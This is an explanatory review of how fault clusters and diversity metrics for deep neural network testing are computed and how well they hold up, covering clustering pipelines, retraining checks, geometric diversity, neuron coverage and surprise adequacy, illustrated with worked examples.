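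One cause may be split across several clusters because its images differ in other ways. For each planted cause, the researchers took ten images from every class, so the dark images of heads included all nine head positions. VGG-16's features probably reflect the position as well as the darkness. Eight causes and nine positions give 72 combinations, and the best pipeline formed 77 clusters for that system. For gaze, four causes and eight directions give 32 combinations, and it formed 26 clusters. The match is worse for the drowsiness and back-seat systems, so this is only a possible explanation.

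If it is correct, a dark image of a head turned left and a dark image of a head turned right can count as two faults, much as SAFE separated hidden left eyes from hidden right ones.

Attaoui and colleagues consider the extra clusters a minor problem. They want to help an engineer find every cause, and an engineer can quickly recognise that several clusters all show dark images. They estimate that viewing 174 clusters is still 91% less work than viewing every image. This is a fair argument for using clusters to inspect failures, but it doesn't justify comparing test generators by the number of clusters, because nobody merges the duplicates before counting.

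### Causes behind few failures

In the tests so far, every planted cause in a system had the same number of images. Real causes rarely occur equally often, so the researchers built ten more sets of failures for each system, with a random number of images for each cause. The median cause accounted for 18% of the failures in its set, and the researchers called any cause below that infrequent.

For VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, coverage was 100% for frequent causes and 85% for infrequent ones, and purity fell from 100% to 94%. With K-means instead of DBSCAN, coverage fell much more, from 87% to 46%.

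The DBSCAN pipeline still worked well for causes behind 5% to 10% of the failures, covering about 90% of these causes with a purity above 70%. No pipeline did well for causes behind less than 5% of the failures. DBSCAN tends to label such small groups of images as noise or attach them to a neighbouring cluster.

A cluster count can therefore be too high for common causes and too low for rare ones, and these errors needn't cancel out. A network with two common causes, each split into six clusters, would have a count of 12, while one with ten rare causes, four of them discarded as noise, would have a count of six.

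Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept that deleting noise loses rare faults, but they argue that this matters little in practice because few points are noise and testing should focus on faults that cause many mispredictions. For their 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, 56 of the 1,707 test errors were noise, or about 3%. Their share of the faults could be larger, because those 56 errors could be stray members of the 187 known clusters or as many as 56 further faults. Rarity is also a poor reason to ignore a fault in safety work, since a rare failure can be dangerous.

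### Retraining on part of a cluster

The retraining test works even when the causes are unknown. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took one cluster of mispredictions, added a random 85% of its images to the original training set, and retrained the network. They then tested the new network on the remaining 15% of the cluster and on all the other clusters. If the cluster has a single cause, learning from most of its images should also fix the rest, while clusters with different causes should improve much less.

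They repeated this five times, with a new random split each time, for each of the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks. The original networks scored 0% on every cluster because the clusters contain only their errors.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to four kinds of data: handwritten digits, road images for predicting steering angles, Android apps and film reviews. For each, they used one network and three randomly chosen clusters.

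| Data | Clusters tested | Accuracy on the held-out 15% | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 10 largest | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 10 largest | 69% | 29.80% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 3 random | 67% | 21% |
| Driving (Udacity) | 3 random | 87% | 19% |
| Malware (AndroZoo) | 3 random | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 3 random | 79% | 16% |

The first figure, 66.64%, is probably a typing error, because the ten scores it is based on average 64.64%. The difference is too small to matter.

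In all 32 cases, the target cluster improved much more than the other clusters did. For the 12-layer network, the lowest score on a held-out part was 55%, and the highest average on the other clusters was 28.60%. In the later study, the smallest gap was 33 percentage points, for a film-review cluster. That study is a useful check because it used different features, DBSCAN instead of HDBSCAN, and clusters picked at random instead of by size.

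Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues are more careful, writing that retraining validates their fault estimates only indirectly because there is "no direct way to check" how accurate those estimates are.

### Why did the other clusters improve?

Accuracy on the untouched clusters rose from 0% to between 16% and 32%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. A simpler possibility is that the rise comes from chance in training. Two equally accurate versions of a network can make different errors because of, for example, the order of the training images. If the old and new versions are both 83% accurate and share 72% of their errors, the new one gets 28% of the old errors right without being more accurate overall.

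The published numbers fit this explanation. The researchers added each of the ten clusters separately to the 12-layer network's training set, and the network's average accuracy on the other clusters was always between 27.06% and 28.60%. If the improvement came from related faults, one might expect some clusters to raise accuracy on the others more than this. The evidence isn't conclusive, because averaging over 186 clusters hides most differences.

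Neither study describes retraining the network on the original training set alone and testing it on every cluster. This control would settle whether each cluster stands for a separate fault. If the control also scored about 28%, then adding a cluster fixed almost nothing outside it, and about 39 of the 67 points on the held-out images would be due to the added images. If it scored close to 0%, the added images must have helped with many other clusters, and the clusters would look less like separate faults.

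The clusters in the 12-layer network's test also contain training images, which made up 1,173 of its 2,880 errors. The held-out 15% may include some of these images, since the description of the test doesn't rule it out. They would still be in the original training set, so the network could learn them directly during retraining, which could raise the scores for both the held-out images and the other clusters.

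### Would the test notice duplicates?

If HDBSCAN has split one fault into two clusters, retraining on one should also fix the other, so comparing the two directly would show the duplicate. But the studies report only the average over all other clusters. With 186 other clusters, one duplicate that improved to 67% would raise the average from 27.74% to about 27.95%, and ten duplicates would raise it by only about two points. The low average is therefore compatible with a lot of splitting, which the planted causes suggest is common. A table of how much each cluster improves after retraining on each of the others would be more informative, but it would take 187 rounds of retraining for this network.

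The class labels make the test even less informative. Aghababaeyan and colleagues include the true and predicted classes among the features they cluster, so a cluster may consist mostly of, for example, cats that the network labelled as dogs. Adding these images to the training set makes the network more likely to label similar pictures as cats. The held-out images are also cats labelled as dogs, so the network does better on them too, perhaps even if it got one wrong because of the background and another because of the pose. Most of the other clusters involve a different pair of classes. If the 187 clusters were spread evenly over the 90 possible pairs, only about one of the 186 comparison clusters would have the same pair. The test might give similar results for groups formed by class pair alone.

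The film review classifier can make only two kinds of error, calling a positive review negative or a negative one positive. If retraining on a cluster only pushed the network towards one answer, it should also fix the other clusters with the same kind of error, which might be about half of them. Average accuracy on the other clusters would then be around 40%. It was 16%, which suggests that the clusters captured something more specific than the direction of the error. The result for malware, which also has two kinds of error, is less clear. Accuracy on the other clusters averaged 32%, and reached 42% after retraining on one of the three clusters.

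The choice of clusters also limits the test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the ten largest because smaller ones had too few images. The 12-layer network's clusters contain about 15 errors on average, so the held-out 15% of a typical cluster would be two images. The test therefore covers the clusters that are easiest to learn from and leaves out most of the 187 faults in the published count. Picking clusters at random, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids the bias towards large clusters, but the clusters can still be too small. Their two malware classifiers each made only about 165 errors on the original test set, and a cluster with 40 of those would have six in its held-out part.

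Both studies also used heatmaps to inspect the clusters' features, with a row for each failing input and a column for each feature. Rows from a good cluster have similar patterns, so a heatmap can help detect a badly formed one. It can't show that the inputs share a cause. The algorithm grouped them because their features were similar, so their rows should look alike whether or not the cause is the same.

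Another check is whether fault clusters merely follow the usual groupings in the data, such as different styles of the digit 7. Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and drew random samples of 100 to 400 images. They then counted the general clusters and the fault clusters in each sample. The two counts had no significant positive correlation in any of eight comparisons. This is mild evidence that the fault clusters reflect something about the network's errors and not just the variety of the images. However, each comparison used only 60 samples, so a weak relationship would be easy to miss.

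### What a published fault count can mean

The planted causes show that reasonable pipelines can disagree about the number of clusters by a factor of more than ten. The scores that researchers use to choose between pipelines also vary widely. Zhang and colleagues' Silhouette scores for film reviews depended heavily on which language model supplied the features. For malware, replacing UMAP with PCA took the DBCV score from 0.91 to −0.47. A score that far below zero means that the clusters are not really separate groups. The PCA pipeline would still return a number of clusters, and a reader could not tell from that number alone that the clusters were poorly separated.

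Choosing the pipeline with the best score helps, but a pipeline can separate the causes well and still give a count several times too high. Some of the gaps between clusters could be a product of UMAP's compression, though results on the planted causes suggest that many are real. With VGG-16 and DBSCAN, coverage was 65.8% without compression, 54.6% with PCA and 96.7% with UMAP. But the UMAP version also found 174 clusters for 28 causes.

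Dividing every count by six would not correct for this, because the amount of splitting varies too much between systems. VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN formed 77 clusters for the head-position network, which had eight planted causes, and 13 for the drowsiness network, which had four.

Changing the pipeline can reverse which network has more clusters. The steering and car-position networks had four planted causes each. With ResNet-50 features, UMAP and DBSCAN, the steering network had 44 clusters and the car-position network had 27. With ResNet-50 features and HDBSCAN, they had 3 and 74. So the 85 clusters that Aghababaeyan and colleagues report for LeNet-5 on MNIST and the 187 they report for the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 don't show that the second network has about twice as many faults. Their published counts also come from the settings they finally chose, and they give no range for the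 other settings.

Comparing two sets of tests on the same network, with the same clusters, is safer. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues do this when they rank methods for selecting test inputs. The same splitting then applies to every method, but some may benefit from it more than others. Suppose a pipeline splits darkness into nine clusters, one for each head position, and gives masks, sunglasses and hands one cluster each. A generator that only darkens images, but does so for every head position, gets credit for nine faults, while one that finds the masks, sunglasses and hands gets credit for three. The first generator's lead would be much more convincing if it remained after merging clusters that the same retraining fixes, or under several quite different pipelines.

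## How is the diversity of a set of failures measured?

Because cluster counts depend so much on the pipeline, many researchers score the variety of a set of inputs without first grouping the failures. Some scores compare the inputs themselves, while others compare the labels the network gives them or the activity inside the network. Every formula leaves something out, and two sensible scores can rank the same two sets in opposite orders.

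### Volume and spread in feature space

Geometric diversity treats each input as an arrow in feature space and scores a set by the volume that its arrows span. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction span a thin sliver, while two at right angles span a full square. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the measure from machine learning, where researchers use it to pick varied training examples. They put the VGG-16 features of each input in one row of a matrix V and compute

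G(S) = det(V Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of V Vᵀ is the dot product of the feature vectors of inputs *i* and *j*, and the determinant of this table is the squared volume.

For two vectors of length 1, the table has 1s on the diagonal and the cosine of the angle between them, *c*, in the other two places, so its determinant is 1 − *c*². Two failures whose vectors are at right angles (*c* = 0) score 1, two similar failures with a cosine of 0.9 score 0.19, and two identical failures score 0.

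Adding an input multiplies the score by the squared distance from its vector to the line, plane or larger flat space that the existing vectors span, so a near-copy greatly lowers the score. Three failures with vectors at right angles score 1, but adding a near-copy of one of them (*c* = 0.99) lowers the score to 0.02. That is below the 0.19 for two similar failures, although the set still contains three quite different ones. Adding a vector longer than 1 can instead raise the score, so only sets of the same size can be compared fairly.

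An exact duplicate makes the score 0, so testers have to delete duplicates first. A set with more inputs than features also scores 0, however varied it is, because *m* features allow at most *m* independent directions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues require the set to be smaller than the number of features. For larger sets, they propose taking the features from the deepest VGG-16 layer that has enough of them. They also report the logarithm of the determinant, because the determinant can be too large for a computer to store.

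Rescaling the features separately for each set, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues' description suggests they do, can hide repetition by stretching out tight clusters. Ten near-identical images of the digit 5 with values from 0.50 to 0.51 on some feature would run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, just as ten unrelated digits would. Taking the minimum and maximum from one shared pool of inputs avoids this.

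Standard deviation is simpler. For each feature, the tester computes the standard deviation across the set, then combines the results into one number by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root:

STD(S) = √( Σⱼ (1/*n*) Σᵢ (Vᵢⱼ − μⱼ)² ).

Here *n* is the number of inputs, Vᵢⱼ is feature *j* of input *i*, and μⱼ is the mean of feature *j*. The result is a kind of average distance from the centre of the set.

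Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out a weakness of this score, which is that two tight groups far apart can score as high as a set of inputs that all differ. Four failures on the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 score 0.71, and so do two failures on one corner and two on the opposite corner. If the four different failures each move halfway towards the centre, their score falls to 0.35, well below the 0.71 of the set with only two kinds of failure.

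### Compressing the set

Normalized compression distance needs no geometry. A file compressor saves space by storing repeated material once, so similar files take up less room when compressed together. If C(S) is the compressed size of the whole set, the first step is

NCD₁(S) = (C(S) − smallest C(*s*)) / largest C(S without *s*),

where *s* stands for each single input in turn. The final score is the largest NCD₁ among the set and all its subsets. If two files compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,100 bytes together, the score is (1,100 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.1. If they need 2,000 bytes together, the score is 1.

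Taking the largest value over all subsets can give a high score to a set made up mostly of near-copies. Suppose a set contains two near-copies and one unrelated file, and the three compress together to 2,100 bytes. NCD₁ for the whole set is 1,100 / 2,000 = 0.55, but one near-copy and the unrelated file score 1 as a pair, so the set scores 1. Ninety-nine near-copies and one unrelated file would also score at least 1.

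### Adding classes one at a time

Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether the three scores rise as a set becomes more varied. They picked a class at random, such as deer, and drew 20 sets of 100 images from it. They scored the sets, replaced half of each with images from a second class, such as trucks, and scored them again. They kept adding classes in equal shares until each set had about ten images from each of the ten classes.

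Geometric diversity rose with each added class on all the datasets. Standard deviation mostly rose, but dipped slightly at seven classes on MNIST and between nine and ten classes on CIFAR-10. The compression distance did not rise consistently, and its average stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 whether the sets held one class or ten.

The researchers suspect that the compressor doesn't suit the way they stored the features. The rule about subsets may also contribute, since almost any 100 images include a few that compress badly together. They tried several compressors, and bzip2 worked best. They also tried raw MNIST pixels instead of features, with similarly poor results. Scoring one set of 100 inputs took about an hour, and they dropped the measure.

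The experiment is good evidence that geometric diversity rises when a set gains new classes, and *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) still uses the result this way. It is weaker evidence about failures, because the researchers drew ordinary images by class and VGG-16 learned its features by telling classes apart. The experiment didn't test whether the score also rises when a set of thin 5s gains some slanted 5s, which is closer to what a tester needs to know.

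All three scores also don't depend on the network under test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted this so that testers could score unlabelled images without running the network. But two similar 5s that the network labels as a 6 and a 3 add almost nothing to the volume, even if they fail for different reasons.

### Counting cells on a feature map

Zohdinasab and colleagues measure diversity with a feature map, a grid whose axes are measured features of the input, such as the boldness and rotation of a digit. They place every input in one cell and count the cells that contain at least one failing input, a number they call the mapped misbehaviours. A thousand failing images of a 5 with the same boldness and rotation therefore count once.

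A second measure, misbehaviour sparseness, describes how far apart those cells are. For each failing cell, the tester finds the distance to the farthest other failing cell, then averages these distances:

MS = (1/|MM|) Σᵢ maxⱼ dist(*i*, *j*),

where MM is the set of failing cells. The distance is the number of steps across plus the number of steps up or down. For failures in cells (1,1), (1,2) and (9,9), the farthest distances are 16, 15 and 16, so the sparseness is 47/3, or 15.7. For cells (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), they are 1, 2 and 2, and the sparseness is 5/3, or 1.7.

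The two sets have the same number of failing cells and share two of them. Moving one failure raised the sparseness ninefold, because every cell in the clump is now scored by its distance to the same outlier. Larger clumps have the same problem. Nine failing cells in a 3 × 3 block in one corner of a 25 × 25 map have a sparseness of 3.3. One more failure in the opposite corner raises it to 46.2, out of a maximum of 48. Twenty-five failing cells spaced evenly from edge to edge of the map score only 38.4. The median distance between pairs of failing cells would separate these sets properly, since it is 2 for the block with its outlier and 18 for the even spread.

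Zohdinasab and colleagues compute the same two measures for all generated inputs, failing or not, to see how much of the map a generator has visited. They call these versions filled cells and coverage sparseness.

The number of mapped misbehaviours depends on how many cells the grid has and what range it covers. Suppose six failures have boldness values of 10, 12, 14, 16, 60 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. With 10 intervals they fall into 3 cells, with 25 into 5, and with 50 into 6. Zohdinasab and colleagues use up to 25 cells per feature and set the ends of each axis from the lowest and highest values that any of the compared tools produced. If another tool makes one digit with a boldness of 300, each of the 25 cells becomes three times as wide, and the same six failures fall into 4 cells instead of 5. The comparison is fair in that all tools share a grid, but counts from different papers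 can't be compared.

The choice of features matters more. In one driving experiment, Zohdinasab and colleagues ran their generator on the same car with five pairs of features. Mapping the car's average lane position against the variation in its steering gave an average of 53.4 failing cells from about 183 failures. Mapping lane position against the number of turns gave fewer failing cells from more failures, about 213. The features also guide the search, so the runs themselves differed. But part of the gap probably comes from the axes, because the number of turns is a whole number and a road with ten control points has room for only a few.

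Measuring diversity by features misses differences that the chosen features don't capture. Three assessors noticed that handwritten digits differ in smoothness, meaning whether their corners are sharp or rounded, but they agreed on how smooth a digit was only 66% of the time. The best formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05 with their ratings. The researchers dropped the feature, so two failing digits that differ only in their corners always share a cell. In some domains, nobody has suitable features. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) leaves Zohdinasab and colleagues' tool out of its experiments because the researchers had neither ready-made features for their environments nor the expertise to design them.

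### Counting wrong labels

Measures based on the output are the cheapest. Suppose a generator starts from four seeds:

- From one 5 it makes four failures, which the network labels 6, 6, 6 and 3.
- From another 5 it makes two failures, and the network labels both as 6.
- From a 7 it makes one failure, which the network labels as 1.
- From a 4 it makes none.

Seed coverage is the share of seeds with at least one failure, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Duan and colleagues also count the distinct wrong labels for each seed and average over the seeds, which gives (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1. With ten classes, a seed can have at most 9 distinct wrong labels.

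*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) defines the "diversity of failures" as the number of distinct wrong labels among all failures, which is 3 here (6, 3 and 1). Counting distinct pairs of original and wrong labels also gives 3 (5→6, 5→3 and 7→1).

Seed coverage stops being informative when the generator has many attempts. Duan and colleagues allowed 10,000 attempts per seed, and two of the three generators they compared covered 98% to 100% of the seeds. They treat seed coverage as a check that the failures don't all come from a few seeds.

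Labels per seed has the opposite weakness, because it ignores repetition across seeds. Ten 5s that are all misclassified as 6s score 1, the same as ten different digits that are each misclassified as a different wrong digit. The score can also reward a generator for changing the picture too much, since an 8 that really becomes a 9 in one image and a 3 in another is credited with two wrong labels. Duan and colleagues check for this by using a separate pretrained network to measure how far each generated image has drifted from its seed.

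When a failure is a disagreement between two networks, neither label is necessarily wrong, so Duan and colleagues count unordered pairs of labels. A disagreement between 8 and 9 is the same pair whichever network predicted 8. Ten classes allow 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. A generator with more failures has more chances to hit a new pair, and the number of failures per generator in their MNIST comparison ranged from 264 to 2,756. They therefore report a second score, for which they randomly sample the same number of failures from each generator, equal to the smallest total. Most measures in this field would benefit from this simple correction.

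A tester who can look at only some of the failures may also care how early the different types appear. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* counts the distinct class pairs found after each failure, adds up these running totals, and divides by the sum for the best possible order. If the first five failures have types a, a, b, c and c, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 10. The best possible order gives 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 12, so the ratio is 0.83.

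All these measures treat failures with the same labels as identical. *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks* (2022) instead compares the network's full outputs, which in a classifier are one confidence value per class. Two images of a 5 that the network labels as 6 can then count as different if the network's second choice was 3 for one and 8 for the other. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) creates labels for steering networks by dividing the steering range into 25 intervals of 2 degrees each.

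Some measures compare how the failing tests were generated, not the failures themselves. *EMBERS* (2026) describes a tool for testing deep research systems, which are language models that search for sources and write an answer. The tool treats two failures as more likely to expose different weaknesses if they came from different seed questions or from different rules for altering a question. The seed and rule are easy to record, but a single weakness could cause failures in all 100 combinations of 20 seeds and 5 rules.

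### How evenly do the failures spread?

Counting types or clusters ignores how many failures each one has. Entropy takes this into account. If a share *p* of the failures falls in each type, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log *p*.

Shannon entropy, H, is 0 when all the failures have one type and highest when every type has an equal share. Dividing H by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of types, gives a score from 0 to 1 that ecologists call Pielou's evenness. For example, 100 failures of four types score 1 if there are 25 of each type, but 0.12 if 97 are of one type and the other three types have one each. Harel-Canada and colleagues use this score to check whether a set of tests makes a network predict a few labels much more often than the others.

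*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) applies entropy to clusters of failures. The paper tests agents that learned by trial and error to park a car, drive around a track or make a simulated humanoid walk. It clusters the failures twice, once by the starting conditions (such as the car's position and the occupied parking spaces) and once by what the agent did (such as the car's path). The count of unique failures is the number of clusters of agent behaviour that contain at least one failure. The clustering uses k-means and adds a cluster only if it raises the Silhouette score by at least 20%, which keeps the counts low.

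A set of failures can look diverse when grouped by path but repetitive when grouped by starting conditions. On the parking task, an older generator produced a median of 14.5 failures per run, which formed five clusters of paths. The entropy of the paths was 49.37, apparently as a percentage of the maximum, but the median entropy of the starting conditions was 0. Entropy can't be negative, so in at least half of the 50 runs every failure began from the same kind of situation.

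Entropy can also fall when a generator finds a new type of failure. Ten failures of one type and ten of another have an entropy of 1 bit. If the generator then adds 80 more of the first type and five of a third, the entropy drops to 0.72 bits, even though the set now contains one more type. It is therefore best to report entropy next to the number of types, as Bartlett and colleagues do.

### Variety inside the network

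Another group of measures records how varied the network's internal responses are. They are based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that use such measures to create, choose or judge tests. High coverage does not by itself show that a set of tests finds more faults.

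Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold *t*:

NC = (number of neurons whose value exceeds *t* for some input) / (number of neurons).

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same definition. Harel-Canada and colleagues write "for all" inputs in the formula instead, which must be a mistake, because coverage would then fall as tests were added. If a network has six neurons and a failing image of a 5 activates neurons 1 to 4, coverage is 4/6. A near-copy that activates the same four neurons leaves coverage unchanged, while a failing image of a 7 that activates neurons 3 to 5 raises it to 5/6.

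Neuron coverage can depend heavily on the threshold *t*. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' example of a network with six neurons, coverage is 4/6 with *t* at 0 and 1/6 with *t* at 0.75. For the eight networks in their experiments, ordinary test images covered 85.61% of the neurons on average at the lower threshold and 1.20% at the higher one. At 0, a varied set of failures can add little coverage. Neuron coverage also counts each neuron separately, so it does not increase when an input activates a new combination of already covered neurons.

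Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) defined finer versions of neuron coverage in *DeepGauge*. They first recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data.

- **k-multisection neuron coverage** cuts that range into *k* equal sections and reports the share of sections that the inputs reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and *k* is 5, failures with values of 1, 1.5 and 9 reach the first and last sections, or 2/5.
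- **Neuron boundary coverage** looks outside the range. It adds the neurons that some input pushes above their highest training value to those that some input pushes below their lowest, and divides by twice the number of neurons. **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the upper side and divides by the number of neurons.
- **Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one input.
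- **Top-k neuron patterns** counts the different combinations of most active neurons across all the layers.

Finer measures create other problems. One input reaches at most one section per neuron, so a small set can't score highly when *k* is large. Ma and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection and set *k* to 10,000, so the highest possible score was 50%. Pattern counts have the opposite problem. Nearly every input can have its own pattern, and counting patterns is then almost the same as counting inputs. The 10,000 MNIST test images produced 1,136 patterns in LeNet-5 with *k* at 1, but 9,684 with *k* at 3. In two larger networks, the 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns even with *k* at 1.

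Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that all these measures only count neurons that meet some condition, so a neuron value just above the training range counts the same as one far above it. They proposed measuring how surprising each input is, meaning how much its list of neuron values, which they call its activation trace, differs from those the training data produced.

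One version of surprise estimates how common traces like the new one were in training. It places a smooth bump on every training trace, adds the bumps up to get a density, and takes the negative logarithm. A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. The other version, which works only for classifiers, finds the nearest training trace that the network assigned to the same class as the new input, then the trace nearest to that one from any other class. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second. For example, suppose the network classifies a new image as the digit 6. If the nearest training trace of a 6 is 3 units away, and the nearest trace of another digit is 6 units from that training trace, the surprise is 0.5.

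For a failing input, the method uses the class that the network wrongly predicted. For example, it compares a 5 that the network labels as a 6 with training images that the network also labels as 6s.

Surprise coverage then divides the range from 0 to a chosen upper limit U into *n* equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one input. For example, if U is 2 and there are four buckets, four failures with surprises of 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 1.7 fill the first and last buckets, so the coverage is 50%. If U is 8, all four failures are in the first bucket, and the coverage is 25%. Some limit is necessary because, as Kim and colleagues note, an input can be endlessly surprising but irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. The larger problem is that surprise reduces each input to one number, so a thin 5 and a slanted 7 that are equally surprising fill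 the same bucket, however differently the network processes them.

### Two sets under the same measures

Suppose two generators each try four seeds on a digit classifier and return four failures. Set P has three near-copies of a thin 5, all from one seed, which the network labels as 6s, and a slanted 7 that it labels as a 1. Set Q has four 5s, each from a different seed, and the network labels them all as 6s. One is thin, one is tilted, one has a broken stroke and one has a nearly closed loop.

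Suppose also that every feature vector has length 1. In P, the three near-copies have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other and 0 with the 7. In Q, every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. On a feature map, P's failures are in cells (2,3), (2,3), (2,4) and (20,15), and Q's are in (2,3), (6,12), (12,5) and (9,9). For the entropy, assume that a clustering algorithm puts the three near-copies in one cluster and every other failure in its own cluster.

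| Measure | Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failing inputs | 4 | 4 |
| Geometric diversity | 0.0003 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.612 |
| Mapped misbehaviours | 3 | 4 |
| Misbehaviour sparseness | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Seed coverage | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct wrong labels per seed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distinct class pairs | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy over clusters (bits) | 0.81 | 2 |

Q looks about a thousand times more varied than P by geometric diversity, and it also looks more varied by mapped misbehaviours, both seed measures and entropy. P looks more varied by sparseness and class pairs because of its one slanted 7. Standard deviation is nearly the same for the two sets.

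Among the activation measures, plain neuron coverage might be higher for P, since a 7 labelled as a 1 probably activates some neurons that no 5 does. The k-multisection version would probably be higher for Q, because four different 5s give each neuron four somewhat different values, while P's three near-copies give it almost the same value.

The scores alone don't show which generator found more faults. If all four 5s in Q fail because the training data had too few 5s with narrow loops, Q contains one fault and P may contain two, and the count of class pairs ranks the sets correctly. If a thin stroke, a tilt, a break and a closed loop each cause a failure for a different reason, Q contains four faults, and geometric diversity is the better measure.

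## Does a more diverse test set reveal more faults?

A person usually has to check whether a network is right about an input, so testers often have thousands of inputs but can label only one or two hundred. Picking diverse inputs seems sensible because labeling near-copies wastes effort. Most experiments on diversity therefore select tests from an existing pool instead of generating new ones.

### Random sets, ranked by diversity

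For each of six networks, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000). They measured each set's diversity in two ways, geometric diversity and standard deviation, and counted the fault clusters that its mispredictions fell into. They then computed the Spearman correlation between each diversity measure and the number of fault clusters, which compares how the two rank the sets. It is 1 if the more diverse set always hits more faults and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

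Geometric diversity had a positive and statistically significant correlation with the number of faults in all 30 combinations of network and set size, while standard deviation had one in ten. The link is weak, though. On four of the networks, the correlations for geometric diversity ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 and averaged 0.31. With a correlation of 0.31, the more diverse of two random sets reveals more faults roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

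The 20 correlations for those four networks are also more alike than expected. Each comes from only 60 sets, so estimates should scatter by about 0.12 around the true value. If the true correlation were 0.31, some estimates should be near 0.1 and others near 0.5, but all 20 fall between 0.25 and 0.39. Correlations for neuron coverage and related measures, computed on the same sets of images, range from −0.30 to 0.36. Aghababaeyan and colleagues do not comment on this, and a replication by another group would be useful.

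The coverage measures did much worse. Testing seven of them in the same 30 combinations gave 210 correlations with faults, of which 18 were positive and significant, compared with about five expected by chance. The best measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, had a positive and significant correlation in five of the 30 combinations, and distance-based surprise coverage had none. Coverage and geometric diversity also showed little relationship, with 13 of 175 correlations positive and significant.

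### Both sides of the comparison use VGG-16

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 features both to compute diversity and to form the fault clusters. A test set that spreads widely through this feature space will tend to reach more clusters, so the correlation between diversity and faults could arise even if the clusters had nothing to do with the causes of failure.

Their finding that fault clusters don't simply follow the general clusters of the test images is somewhat reassuring, but they checked only two of the networks and still used the shared features. A stronger check would measure diversity with one feature extractor and form the fault clusters with another.

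There is a second difficulty, which concerns the number of errors in each set. The 12-layer CIFAR-10 network gets 17% of its test images wrong, so a random set of 100 contains about 17 errors. If errors fell evenly among the network's 187 clusters, those 17 would hit

187 × (1 − (186/187)¹⁷) ≈ 16.3

different ones. In a set this small, counting faults is almost the same as counting errors, and anything that correlates with one should correlate with the other. Yet Aghababaeyan and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments, which they left out of the paper, diversity had no significant correlation with the misprediction rate. They suspect that redundant errors blurred the result. That could be right for sets of 1,000, where about 171 errors would hit some 112 clusters. It is harder to believe for sets of 100, unless a few clusters hold most of the errors.

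The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens when a tester deliberately maximises diversity. Random sets of the same size differ only modestly in diversity, and the most diverse possible set may be far more diverse than any of them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues state that they did not study selection.

### The case against neuron coverage

By then, neuron coverage's poor results were not a surprise. The idea behind the measure was that a test which activates new neurons explores new behaviour. Much of the early support for it came from adversarial inputs, images with tiny changes computed to fool the network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite several studies that found no strong link between coverage and misclassification on natural test images.

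Harel-Canada and colleagues had gone further in 2020. They modified existing algorithms for making adversarial images to reward activating more neurons. Higher neuron coverage went with fewer errors found, less natural images, and wrong labels concentrated in a few classes. The coverage measure was meant to spread the tests out, but it made the network's answers more alike.

### Aiming at errors instead

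Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that seeking diverse test inputs copies the wrong part of software testing. General-purpose fuzzers seek variety because a bug could be anywhere in a large program and nobody knows what it looks like. Testers looking for one kind of bug, such as two threads writing to the same memory at once, use directed testing, which favours inputs that bring the program closer to that event. Wang and colleagues say neural networks suit directed testing, because a classifier is a chain of a few simple numerical operations and fails exactly when a wrong class scores higher than the right one.

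A tester can measure how close an input is to failing. Suppose a network gives a picture of a 5 a score of 8 for "5" and 6 for "6", its second choice. The margin is 6 − 8 = −2, and the network fails when the margin rises above 0. If a slight rotation changes the scores to 7 and 6.5, the margin is −0.5, and if extra brightness changes them to 8 and 5, it is −3. A directed tester keeps the rotated picture and alters it further. Wang and colleagues use both this margin and the loss that training tries to minimise.

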